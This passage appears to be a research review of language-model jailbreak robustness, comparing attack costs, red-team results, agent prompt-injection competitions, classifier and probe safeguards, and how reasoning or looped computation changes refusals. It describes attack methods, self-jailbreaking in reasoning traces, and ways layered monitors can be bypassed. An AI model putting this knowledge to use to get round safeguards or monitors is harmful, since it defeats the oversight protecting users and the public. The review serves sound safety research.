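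FAR.AI's headline comparison, from $58 to more than $14,000, also mixes two measures. The $58 is an average over all the jailbreaks found. The $14,200 is for an attacker who tests one combination at a time, drops the weak ones after a quick check and stops at the first confirmed success. Timm and colleagues estimate that, excluding biology, this attacker would spend $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. Using Grok's median of $164 across the five domains, the gap is still at least 87-fold, compared with 245-fold from the headline figures.

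A more serious limitation is that Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, such as GCG, which keep revising a prompt to suit the target. Running these attacks for so many combinations and goals would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed prompts stop working. The exclusion therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose zeros don't measure how well they would resist an attacker who learns from each refusal.

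### What happens when attackers adapt

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, employs people who do exactly that. Xander Davies, who works on its jailbreaking team, described their results in a talk in December 2025. According to Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, the team had broken every model it had tried to test, usually in cooperation with the developer. He measured robustness by how long it took to find a universal jailbreak:

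| What differed | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two models that came out six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Latest models from different providers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Harm domains on one model (other harms, then biological misuse) | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

Davies calls time a rough metric, and the first row is the hardest to interpret. The team broke the older model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes exclude the work of inventing it. The last row is more informative about causes because the model stayed the same.

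Davies saw much less progress on models with open weights, since an attacker who can change the weights can remove the guardrails. According to the published summary of his talk, open models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but he doesn't explain this ratio in the talk itself. In an extreme example from FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), attackers with little skill succeeded against DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested, and a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged.

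A patient attacker can still get dangerous help from models made by companies that did well in FAR.AI's test. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four gave testers a feasible plan for a serious physical attack in under 12 hours. The models tested were older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The office withheld which platform produced which result, so the tests can't rank them.

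Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives more recent figures. Gray Swan is an AI security testing company that pays members of the public to attack anonymous models. In its November 2026 challenge, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold spread across 24 models. On its separate chemical weapons benchmark, the rate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

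That last difference is only fourfold, which seems inconsistent with FAR.AI's result for the same two companies. The models are newer, and Google may have improved its safeguards. But the two measures would show different gaps even for the same pair of models. An attack that works on 85% of requests against one model and 65% against another counts as a universal jailbreak for the first but not for the second. A moderate difference in typical success rates can therefore produce hundreds of universal jailbreaks for one model and none for the other.

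### Do larger or more capable models resist better?

More capable models could plausibly be more robust, because they should be better at recognising a disguised request and working out what the user wants. Davies recalls that when he entered the field, some people thought models would simply become too smart to trick. But capability can also make a model more vulnerable, for example when it can follow a cipher that a weaker model can't read.

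*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in March and April 2025 in which Gray Swan and the UK Institute invited people to attack 22 models acting as agents, with access to simulated tools such as a patient database or a shop. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and over 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed on every type of rule. Instructions planted in documents and other outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests from the user, so the results concern prompt injection as much as jailbreaks.

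The organisers then compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were somewhat more robust, with notable exceptions. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but not correspondingly more robust. Extra computation at run time did not consistently improve robustness either, although the competition did not allow a close enough study of how reasoning before answering affects it.

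Davies made the point in his talk using data from a competition with Gray Swan. The summary gives an R² of 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so differences in GPQA score account for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The competition was apparently the same one, so the two sources shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

A weak correlation among leading models doesn't prove that capability has a weak effect. The 22 models were all fairly capable, and a narrow range of capability tends to hide a relationship that a wider range would show. The correlation could also overstate capability's effect, because if the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safety, part of the correlation is due to spending.

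Studies that vary size within one family avoid some of these problems. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) used Pythia, an open family of models with a consistent architecture and the same pretraining data, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They trained models of 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters to classify text, then added strings of tokens to the text to make them misclassify it. To avoid confusing weak robustness with inability, they counted only examples that a model had classified correctly before the attack.

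The effect of model size depended on the task. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. When they sorted spam from ordinary email, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a third task, comparing the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

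These classifiers had no safety training. Howe and colleagues also tested safety-trained chat versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on harmful requests from StrongREJECT, and each larger model was more robust than the one before. They suspect that safety training explains this trend, because larger models learned more from each adversarial example in their other experiments. If so, size improves robustness mainly when the developer invests in safety training. The classifier results are only indirect evidence about refusal, since mistaking spam for legitimate email is a different failure from helping with a weapon.

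Howe and colleagues found that even when models were trained on examples of attacks, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computation raised the attacker's success rate at every model size they studied. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that it might eventually reverse, though that would require the trend to continue well beyond the sizes they tested. More recently, Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the benefit of size varied by type of attack.

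A capable model can still have weak safeguards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards failed almost completely in FAR.AI's stress test, yet the model was capable enough in chemistry, biology and computer security that Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy to draft the technical goals for their leaderboard.

### Classifiers and monitors around the model

Capability explains little of the gap, which Davies attributes to targeted investment by the companies in additional training and in separate classifiers that detect harmful exchanges. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of current practice, makes a similar division. Developers can work on the model itself, by filtering its pretraining data or training it further afterwards, and they can also monitor its use and control access.

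Some companies filter inputs and outputs with classifiers and also monitor the model's intermediate reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan even if the final answer is in code. Another kind of monitor, often called a probe, checks the model's internal activations for signs of harmful content. Timm and colleagues argue that probes can be harder to evade than text filters because they use the model's own processing of what it is writing.

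Using several layers helps because one prompt has to get past all of them. If three layers each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would get through. In practice, a disguise that gets an attack past one layer will often help it past another, so the real figure would be higher, but it could still be much lower than 10%.

The history of the two strongest providers fits this explanation. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Timm and colleagues think the robustness they measured comes from more than a year of work on these systems. That is reasonable, but the evidence comes from two companies that also differ from xAI and Google in other ways.

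Davies's comparison of harm domains is better evidence. Breaking the same model took 10 minutes for some harms and about 5 hours for biological misuse. Architecture, size and general capability were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the 30-fold difference alone. Davies attributes it to the effort companies have put into biology specifically. Some of the difference could also come from the subject, since a biology jailbreak has to produce accurate technical help over many exchanges, which may be harder to get from any model.

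The most direct test comes from SecureBio, which studies biological risks and could test a model with its classifiers switched off. It examined several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November 2026. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help evading the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the first variant with the biological classifiers disabled refused 2.1% of these requests, while the full production safeguards blocked all of them at the system level. About a week after SecureBio told OpenAI about the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request with the classifiers still disabled.

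This is close to a matched comparison, and it shows that software around a model can produce nearly all the refusals a user sees. But it covers one narrow task, and the requests weren't jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how well the classifiers would resist someone trying to get past them. Nobody has published the equivalent for FAR.AI's leaderboard, which would mean running the same 1,500 combinations on all four models with their classifiers turned off. For now, targeted investment is the best available explanation for the gap between companies, but it is unknown how much of the gap comes from classifiers and how much from safety training.

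### Why none of this isolates architecture

Throughout SecureBio's assessment, every variant with production safeguards refused all the requests. An outsider who could test only the finished product would have recorded 100% refusal both before and after OpenAI's update, and missed that the underlying model went from refusing almost nothing to refusing everything. If a filter blocks a prompt before the model runs, the result contains no information about the model's architecture.

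The problem gets worse when a ranking includes both open and closed models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index of 56 models. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open ones locally, without any safety classifiers. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a motivated attacker could do with each, but a gap between an open model and a closed one on this index could come from the weights, the filters or both.

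Scores for deployed systems can also change without a new release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models from ten developers on a fixed set of biology prompts. Most results were flat over the first month, but in early November 2026 the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. Accurate tests of that model run a few weeks apart could therefore have given different over-refusal rates.

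Even similarities between models are hard to interpret. In the agent competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on another from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models from one provider may share an architecture, but they usually share training data and safety methods too. FAR.AI's four flagships raise the same problem as the hypothetical Alder and Birch, and the flagships' internal designs are also largely secret.

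## Does reasoning before answering make a model harder to jailbreak?

Reasoning makes some models harder to jailbreak and others easier. OpenAI found in 2025 that most attacks on its reasoning models became less successful when the models reasoned for longer. Several studies of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, found that reasoning increased the share of harmful answers. This disagreement is easier to investigate than the differences between companies' flagship models, because some models can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights.

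### A switch that leaves the weights alone

Developers train a reasoning model to write out intermediate steps, called its thinking or reasoning trace, before it answers. Each token still comes from the same kind of network, but the final answer can draw on hundreds or thousands of tokens the model has just written. The extra text could plausibly help the model recognise a disguised harmful request, because it has more room to work out what the user wants. It could also give the model more room to justify complying.

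Qwen3 lets users turn reasoning on or off. As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains, the model normally reasons between two markers. When a user turns thinking off, the software inserts an empty reasoning trace, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. Switching modes at run time therefore depends on earlier training and doesn't change the architecture.

Comparisons between separately trained reasoning and chat models can be misleading. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives an example from outside jailbreaking. Separate reasoning models scored much worse than chat models on a conversational quality called warm restraint. But switching reasoning on made none of 11 models significantly worse and improved three, so the apparent harm came from other differences between the models.

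Even a switch that turns thinking on and off isn't a perfect control. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that the lowest setting of Gemini 3 Flash still leaves a little reasoning on. Qwen3's developers trained the 32-billion-parameter (32B) and 235B models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, whereas most of the smaller models learned both modes from the larger ones. Turning thinking on and off within one Qwen3 model is therefore a fair test, but comparing the effect across sizes also compares two training methods.

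### OpenAI's case for reasoning

OpenAI (2024) argued in the system card for o1, its first series of reasoning models, that being able to reason about safety policies should make a model more robust. OpenAI trained o1 with deliberative alignment, a method it introduced in *Deliberative alignment* (2024) later that month. The method teaches a model the text of safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. When a prompt looks suspicious, the model can identify the relevant rule and draft an answer that follows it.

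A month later, *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more reasoning helps models resist attacks. The researchers attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models, while varying how much the models reasoned. They didn't train the models to resist these attacks or warn them to expect one.

Many of the tests used artificial rules so that it was clear whether an attack had worked. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a passage controlled by an attacker, who might try to make it answer 42 whatever the problem was. When the attacker filled the passage with examples of the wrong behaviour, adding more made the attack succeed more often. But for any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some cases the rate rose before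 it fell, apparently because a model that reasoned very little couldn't follow the attacker's pattern. Longer reasoning also made attacks planted in web pages less successful, and in most settings their success rate fell to zero.

The results for harmful requests were less consistent. Zaremba and colleagues applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 prompts from StrongREJECT and averaged the worst 10% of the responses to each prompt. This score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. Then they let another model rewrite the requests freely, with up to 25 attempts and feedback after each failure. Extra reasoning made little difference against this attacker, which succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

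Zaremba and colleagues attribute this second result to how the judge scored answers. The attacker usually removed the harmful intent from the request, so an informative answer no longer broke OpenAI's policy, but the judge compared the answer with the original request and counted the attack as a success. This explanation is only partly reassuring, because an answer that helps with the original request gives the attacker what they wanted even if the policy allows it.

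The researchers also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. The attackers worked until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
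| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level took twice as many attempts as the lowest. The averages are rough because each level had only 20 successes. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the standard error would be about 2 attempts at the lowest level and 5 at the highest. The increase is probably real, but the three middle levels are too close to rank. Doubling the number of attempts needed also gives little protection against someone willing to make 50.

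Attackers can target the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack, though o1-preview was much more resistant to the prompt. They suggest that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning.

### Newer system cards show small effects

Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmful responses to 1.55% of rule-breaking requests without extended thinking and 0.94% with it. For Opus 4, the rates were 3.12% and 2.33%. Both models gave fewer harmful responses with extended thinking, but the error margins overlap for each model. The test used single requests in English, so it gives little information about determined attackers.

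Prompt injection succeeded less often with extended thinking in one Claude model and slightly more often in two others. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, attacks on computer-use agents succeeded 12.0% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with extended thinking and 14.4% without. For the more robust Mythos Preview, the rates were 0.43% with thinking and 0.39% without. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent with its safeguards on succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and 0% without.

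These differences are tiny compared with those between models. They may also get harder to measure, since The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Cisco found a much larger benefit for Grok 4.1 Fast, where turning reasoning on roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks, but that is unusual among these results.

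### Qwen3 gives more harmful answers with thinking on

*When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that includes many disguised requests. Turning thinking on raised the share of answers that LlamaGuard classified as harmful from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model. With 2,000 queries, increases of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

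The traces suggest that the models failed mainly after recognising that a request was harmful. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases that Mao and colleagues analysed, the model identified the request as harmful in its trace and then answered it anyway. They call this self-jailbreak. In more than half of these cases, the model treated a warning or disclaimer as enough to make the answer acceptable. In most of the others, it supplied an innocent explanation for the request, for example that the user might be a student.

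*The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) tested more attacks and more models. It used four types of jailbreak on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with requests from HarmBench and an older collection, AdvBench. Attack success was higher with thinking on in 29 of the 32 comparisons. On HarmBench, for example, GCG's success rate against the 8B model rose from 13% to 26%. Two closed models whose thinking can be turned on or off, from Alibaba and ByteDance, were also more vulnerable with it on in 12 of 16 comparisons.

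The results consistently point in the same direction, but the exact figures may be unreliable. For all four Qwen3 models, the results for one attack, AutoDAN, match almost to the decimal on AdvBench and HarmBench. Two different sets of requests are unlikely to produce such similar results, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake. Yang also compares different models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which can't isolate the effect of thinking.

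The judging models may also have exaggerated the effect. Yang's instructions to them include a sample answer that contains a thinking trace. If the judging models also read the traces in the actual tests, they could have counted a trace that explored a harmful plan as a successful attack, even if the model then refused. Answers without thinking have no trace, so they can't be miscounted this way.

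Whether a harmful trace should count depends on who can read it. Users of many closed models see only the answer or a summary, while anyone running an open model can read the whole trace. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that longer reasoning made open models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, more robust when attackers couldn't see the intermediate steps, but consistently less robust when they could. This makes sense, since a longer trace has more room for harmful text.

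*How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that reasoning models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks. So the results for Qwen3 aren't isolated, although most of the evidence comes from Chinese open models.

### SafeRBench and the size of the model

*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that thinking could improve or worsen safety within the Qwen3 family. The benchmark has 1,128 harmful queries, balanced across six topics and three levels of severity. GPT-4o rated how risky each answer was and how easily someone could act on it. The benchmark identified explicit refusals by checking answers against a list of standard phrases.

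Thinking made the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, riskier. Mid-sized models became safer, refusing more often and giving less usable harmful advice. But the largest, with 235 billion parameters, gave riskier answers with thinking on. Gao and colleagues attribute this to an "always-help" tendency, in which a very capable model treats a harmful request as if it had a legitimate purpose.

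The proposed explanation sounds like self-jailbreak, but the evidence for a threshold at large sizes is thin because it comes from one model. With thinking on, 80% of the 235B model's answers contained no explicit refusal, compared with 46% for the 32B model. The 235B model's mixture-of-experts architecture doesn't easily explain this, because the 30B-A3B has the same type of architecture and was the safest Qwen3 model in the test, with no explicit refusal in only 30% of its answers. The training method doesn't easily explain it either, since the 32B and 235B models learned to switch modes in the same way. Some other feature of the 235B model's training could be responsible, and size may have little to do with it.

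The SafeRBench results also conflict with the WildJailbreak results, where the 8B, 14B and 32B models all got worse with thinking. SafeRBench doesn't wrap its queries in jailbreaks. Reasoning may help a mid-sized model refuse a plainly harmful request, yet make it more likely to accept the cover story in a disguised one.

### How much the trace changes the outcome

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) is the most detailed study of how thinking affects refusals. It tested four open reasoning models, each from a different family, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. The 2,500 harmful prompts comprised 2,000 from WildJailbreak and 500 from FORTRESS, which covers risks to national security and public safety. Another 2,885 prompts were harmless but resembled requests that models often refuse. Four classifiers judged only the final answers, not the reasoning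 traces.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, looks by far the most robust, but it also refuses nearly half of the harmless prompts.

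Ri and colleagues first asked whether the outcome is predictable before the model does any visible thinking. They recorded the network's final-layer activations at the first token of the trace and trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from them whether the model would eventually refuse. They tested the probe only on prompts it hadn't seen in training.

Their main measure of the probe's accuracy is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation. Pick at random one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer. If $s$ is the probe's score for how likely a refusal is, then, leaving ties aside,

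$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{refused}} > s_{\text{answered}})$$

Across the four models, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is always ranking the pair correctly. When the researchers turned the scores into yes-or-no predictions, the probe was right 76% to 88% of the time, averaged over refusals and answers. The first word of the trace predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the activations, not the choice of word. In similar probes, the signal was weak for most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

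The probe could predict the outcome well even if the model hasn't yet decided. It might detect how dangerous a request looks, and the model might usually refuse dangerous-looking requests after genuine deliberation. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early signal isn't a fault in itself, because some requests are easy to classify. They therefore ran further tests in which they changed the model's thinking.

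In one, they generated eight traces for each prompt and cut them off at various points. From each shortened trace they generated eight final answers. If $q$ is the share of refusals among the eight, they measured disagreement as

$$4q(1-q)$$

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only the first 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2, about what a consistent 95-to-5 split would give, so the model's answer was already quite predictable. But the model had to answer from that point, and the remaining 80% might have changed the result.

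Ri and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing models with and without thinking. They generated 32 answers to each prompt both ways and recorded whether most were refusals. Depending on the model and the set of prompts, the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. The 30% that changed at the lower end is not negligible.

Thinking made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse both. It mostly didn't make the models better at telling the two apart, and none of the four improved on both sets. Someone who tested only the harmful prompts would have concluded that thinking makes GPT-OSS-20B safer and the other three less safe, and would have missed that over-refusal rose in GPT-OSS-20B and fell in the others. Forcing the models to keep thinking past the point where they would normally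 stop made little further difference.

The comparison is cleanest for Qwen3-8B, whose developers trained it to answer after an empty reasoning trace. The other three models weren't trained this way, so some of their changes could come from the unfamiliar format.

Finally, Ri and colleagues looked for moments when a trace changed direction, for example from raising a safety concern to planning an answer. Such swings appeared in only 15% to 34% of traces. To measure each swing's effect, they generated 100 answers from the point just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference, usually because almost all the answers already agreed. When a swing did have an effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

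This complicates the account of self-jailbreak. Mao and colleagues observed models recognising harm in a trace and then giving an innocent explanation, but the explanation may not have caused the harmful answer, since the model might have been about to comply anyway. Still, a minority of the swings that matter are consistent with self-jailbreak, and switching thinking off did reduce harmful answers from Qwen3. The disagreement is mainly about how much of that effect comes from the particular arguments in the trace.

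Thinking also didn't help in two other tasks. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models evaluate sources, and found that Claude and Qwen3 models were no better at noticing impossible statistics with thinking on. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Gemini, Claude and GPT models classified prompts as attacks or ordinary requests, and all of them did better without thinking.

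Ri and colleagues say they didn't study jailbreak attacks directly. Many of their harmful prompts use jailbreak-style disguises, but the prompts were fixed in advance, so no attacker revised them after a refusal. They also didn't test long conversations or the largest models. Their results are good evidence about how four moderate-sized models respond to difficult prompts, but weaker evidence about whether thinking would help against a persistent attacker.

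### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they judge responses. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B complied with 85.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts in the study by Ri and colleagues but gave harmful answers to only 41.4% in the one by Mao and colleagues. This 44-point gap is about seven times the effect of thinking that Mao and colleagues found for this model. The samples may have differed, but so did the judging criteria. Ri and colleagues counted refusals, while Mao and colleagues looked for harmful content, so a vague or useless answer could count as a failure in the first study and as safe in the second. Studies that compare a model with thinking on and off can still be informative if the judge treats both modes alike, but absolute rates aren't comparable across studies.

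How much reasoning helps also depends on the type of attack. It helped OpenAI's models most when a rule was clear and the attacker was trying to distract the model from it, and much less when the attacker could rewrite a harmful request until it looked legitimate. More reasoning makes a clear rule easier to apply, but when a request is ambiguous, the model can find plausible arguments for both complying and refusing.

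Size is a less convincing explanation, because mid-sized Qwen3 models improved in SafeRBench but got worse on WildJailbreak.

The effect of reasoning probably depends most on what the model learned to use it for. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements: the model can separate instructions from data, safety rules exist, the model knows them, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. They argue that extra reasoning helps only with the last. Deliberative alignment is meant to teach the model the rules and give it practice in applying them. A model that learned to reason mainly on mathematics and code may use its extra tokens to work out how to complete a task, even a harmful one.

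*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a related hypothesis, that extra computation helps more when the components of an attack resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, extra computation helped more in models that were already more robust, and differences in model size didn't explain the pattern. This would fit the benefits for OpenAI's o1 and the harm to Qwen3. GPT-OSS-20B also fits, since it was the only one of the four models in the first-token study that refused more with thinking on, though some of the increase was over-refusal.

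Attempts to retrain open models give the explanation mixed support. Ri and colleagues tested six training methods meant to improve safety reasoning and concluded that they generally reduce harmful answers but increase unnecessary refusals. This tradeoff was quite favourable for some models. RAPO, which rewards safety reasoning in proportion to the risk of the request, raised Olmo's refusal rate by 53 percentage points on harmful prompts and by 29 on harmless ones. Olmo therefore became better at telling the two apart, although it now refused half of the harmless prompts. The same method made Phi answer more harmful prompts and refuse more harmless ones.

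A direct test would train two copies of one base model to reason equally well, but teach only one to reason about safety rules. Researchers could then attack both copies with thinking on and off, using attackers that adapt to each one. If thinking made only the safety-trained copy harder to jailbreak, the training explanation would be much stronger. The studies here compare models that also differ in their data, developers and size.

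## Does a looped model stay safe when it runs fewer loops?

As the number of loops falls, the small looped models tested so far become more likely to help with plain harmful requests, sometimes before they lose much of their mathematical ability. The effect on jailbreaks is less clear, and in one study jailbreaks succeeded more often when the model ran more loops. Changing the number of loops is like switching thinking on or off in Qwen3 in that it changes how much a model computes without changing its weights, but extra loops produce no additional text.

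### One block, many passes

In an ordinary transformer, each token's residual stream passes through every layer once. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends the result back through the same block of layers:

$$h_{k+1} = f(h_k, x), \qquad k = 0, \dots, r-1$$

Here $x$ is the input, $h_k$ is the internal state after $k$ loops, and $f$ is the shared block. After $r$ loops, the model predicts the next token from the final state. Since every loop uses the same weights, the operator can choose $r$ at run time, and running fewer loops takes less compute and time.

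The safety studies use two families of looped models. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, which repeats its whole stack of layers and normally runs four loops. Ouro comes with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters, and each size has a base version and a Thinking version with extra training in reasoning. The 1.4B base model scores 41% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after four. Running more than four loops, the most used in the later stages of training, lowers the score slightly.

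The other model is Huginn-0125, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). It has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers: two at the start, four that repeat, and two at the end. With 32 loops, the average in training, a token passes through the equivalent of 132 layers. Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops during pretraining so that the model would work at many depths.

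Zhu and colleagues also made the first safety measurements. They tested Ouro on 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and found that it gave fewer harmful answers as the number of loops rose from one to eight. They suggested that extra loops help the model separate harmful requests from harmless ones. In a two-dimensional plot of the model's internal states, the two kinds of request did move apart as the loops went on.

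### Half the loops, five times the harmful answers

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, asked what would happen if an operator reduced the loops to save money. They used 260 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, and measured how well a model tells them apart with the refusal gap:

$$D = P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmful}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{harmless})$$

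The gap is zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing. The researchers also measured harmful compliance, the share of harmful prompts for which the model gave real help.

Azizi and colleagues discarded repetitive answers so that the judge would not misclassify broken text as harmful help. They removed any answer in which more than 25% of three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2% of adjacent word pairs were the same word twice. The table gives the results for the two Thinking models, with the refusal gap in percentage points. The maths test uses 120 grade-school word problems from GSM8K.

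| Loops | 1.4B: harmful compliance | 1.4B: refusal gap | 1.4B: maths | 2.6B: harmful compliance | 2.6B: refusal gap | 2.6B: maths |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3.8% | 82.7 | 77.5% | 3.5% | 83.4 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 78.5 | 79.2% | 3.8% | 81.5 | 78.3% |
| 2 | 20.5% | 64.4 | 69.2% | 5.4% | 80.1 | 78.3% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 13.3 | 30.8% | 34.4% | 46.3 | 51.7% |

At two loops, the smaller model kept 89% of its maths accuracy and 78% of its refusal gap. Its harmful compliance rose more than fivefold, but that figure exaggerates the contrast with maths because the starting rate was low. An operator who checked only maths accuracy would probably think that running two loops was fine.

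The larger model lost almost nothing at two loops. At one loop, its harmful compliance rose tenfold, but it also lost a third of its maths accuracy, so few operators would choose that setting. Azizi and colleagues conclude that refusal disappears faster than any other ability they measured. At one loop, the refusal gap shrank by a larger proportion than maths accuracy in all three Ouro models they compared, but only the 1.4B Thinking model showed a difference too large to attribute to chance.

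They repeated the measurement in four ways: ordinary generation, forcing the model to stop thinking and answer, cutting each prompt's answers to the same length at every loop count, and generating no text. The first three gave nearly the same refusal gaps at two loops or more. The fourth compared the probabilities each model gave to a fixed complying sentence and a fixed refusal. The 1.4B Thinking model gave the complying sentence the higher probability on 40.5% of harmful prompts at four loops and 77.0% at one. This share barely changed on harmless prompts. The 2.6B Thinking model showed no such effect, so this check supports the finding only for the smaller model.

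To test whether any model would lose its refusals first if it computed less, Azizi and colleagues removed layers from two ordinary dense models and saw the opposite order. With two of its 28 layers gone, Qwen3-1.7B kept 89% of its refusal gap but only 63% of its maths accuracy. The difference from Ouro could come from training as much as from architecture, because Ouro's pretraining taught it to predict text after every loop, whereas the dense models had no training with layers missing.

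### The model detects harm but doesn't refuse

Azizi and colleagues next tested whether running fewer loops kept the model from distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. They trained a probe to make this distinction from the model's internal state after each loop. For the 1.4B Thinking model, the probe's AUROC was 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four, where 1 is perfect. Nearly all the information needed to identify harmful prompts was therefore present after one loop, even though most of the refusals were still missing at that point.

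Azizi and colleagues then computed the refusal direction after each loop, much as Arditi and colleagues did for dense models. Its cosine similarity to the four-loop direction was only 0.49 after one loop, 0.91 after two and 0.99 after three. In the 2.6B Thinking model, which lost less of its refusal behaviour, the similarity was already 0.84 after one loop. Azizi and colleagues infer that the model detects harm early, but that the direction that turns detection into refusal takes several loops to stabilise.

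This may also explain why Zhu and colleagues saw the two kinds of request move apart in the plot. The plot shows only the two directions in which the states vary most, whereas a probe can use any direction, so the information could have been present after one loop without being visible there.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Azizi and colleagues also intervened on the direction. If the model uses it to refuse, removing it at four loops should stop refusals, and adding it at one loop should restore them.

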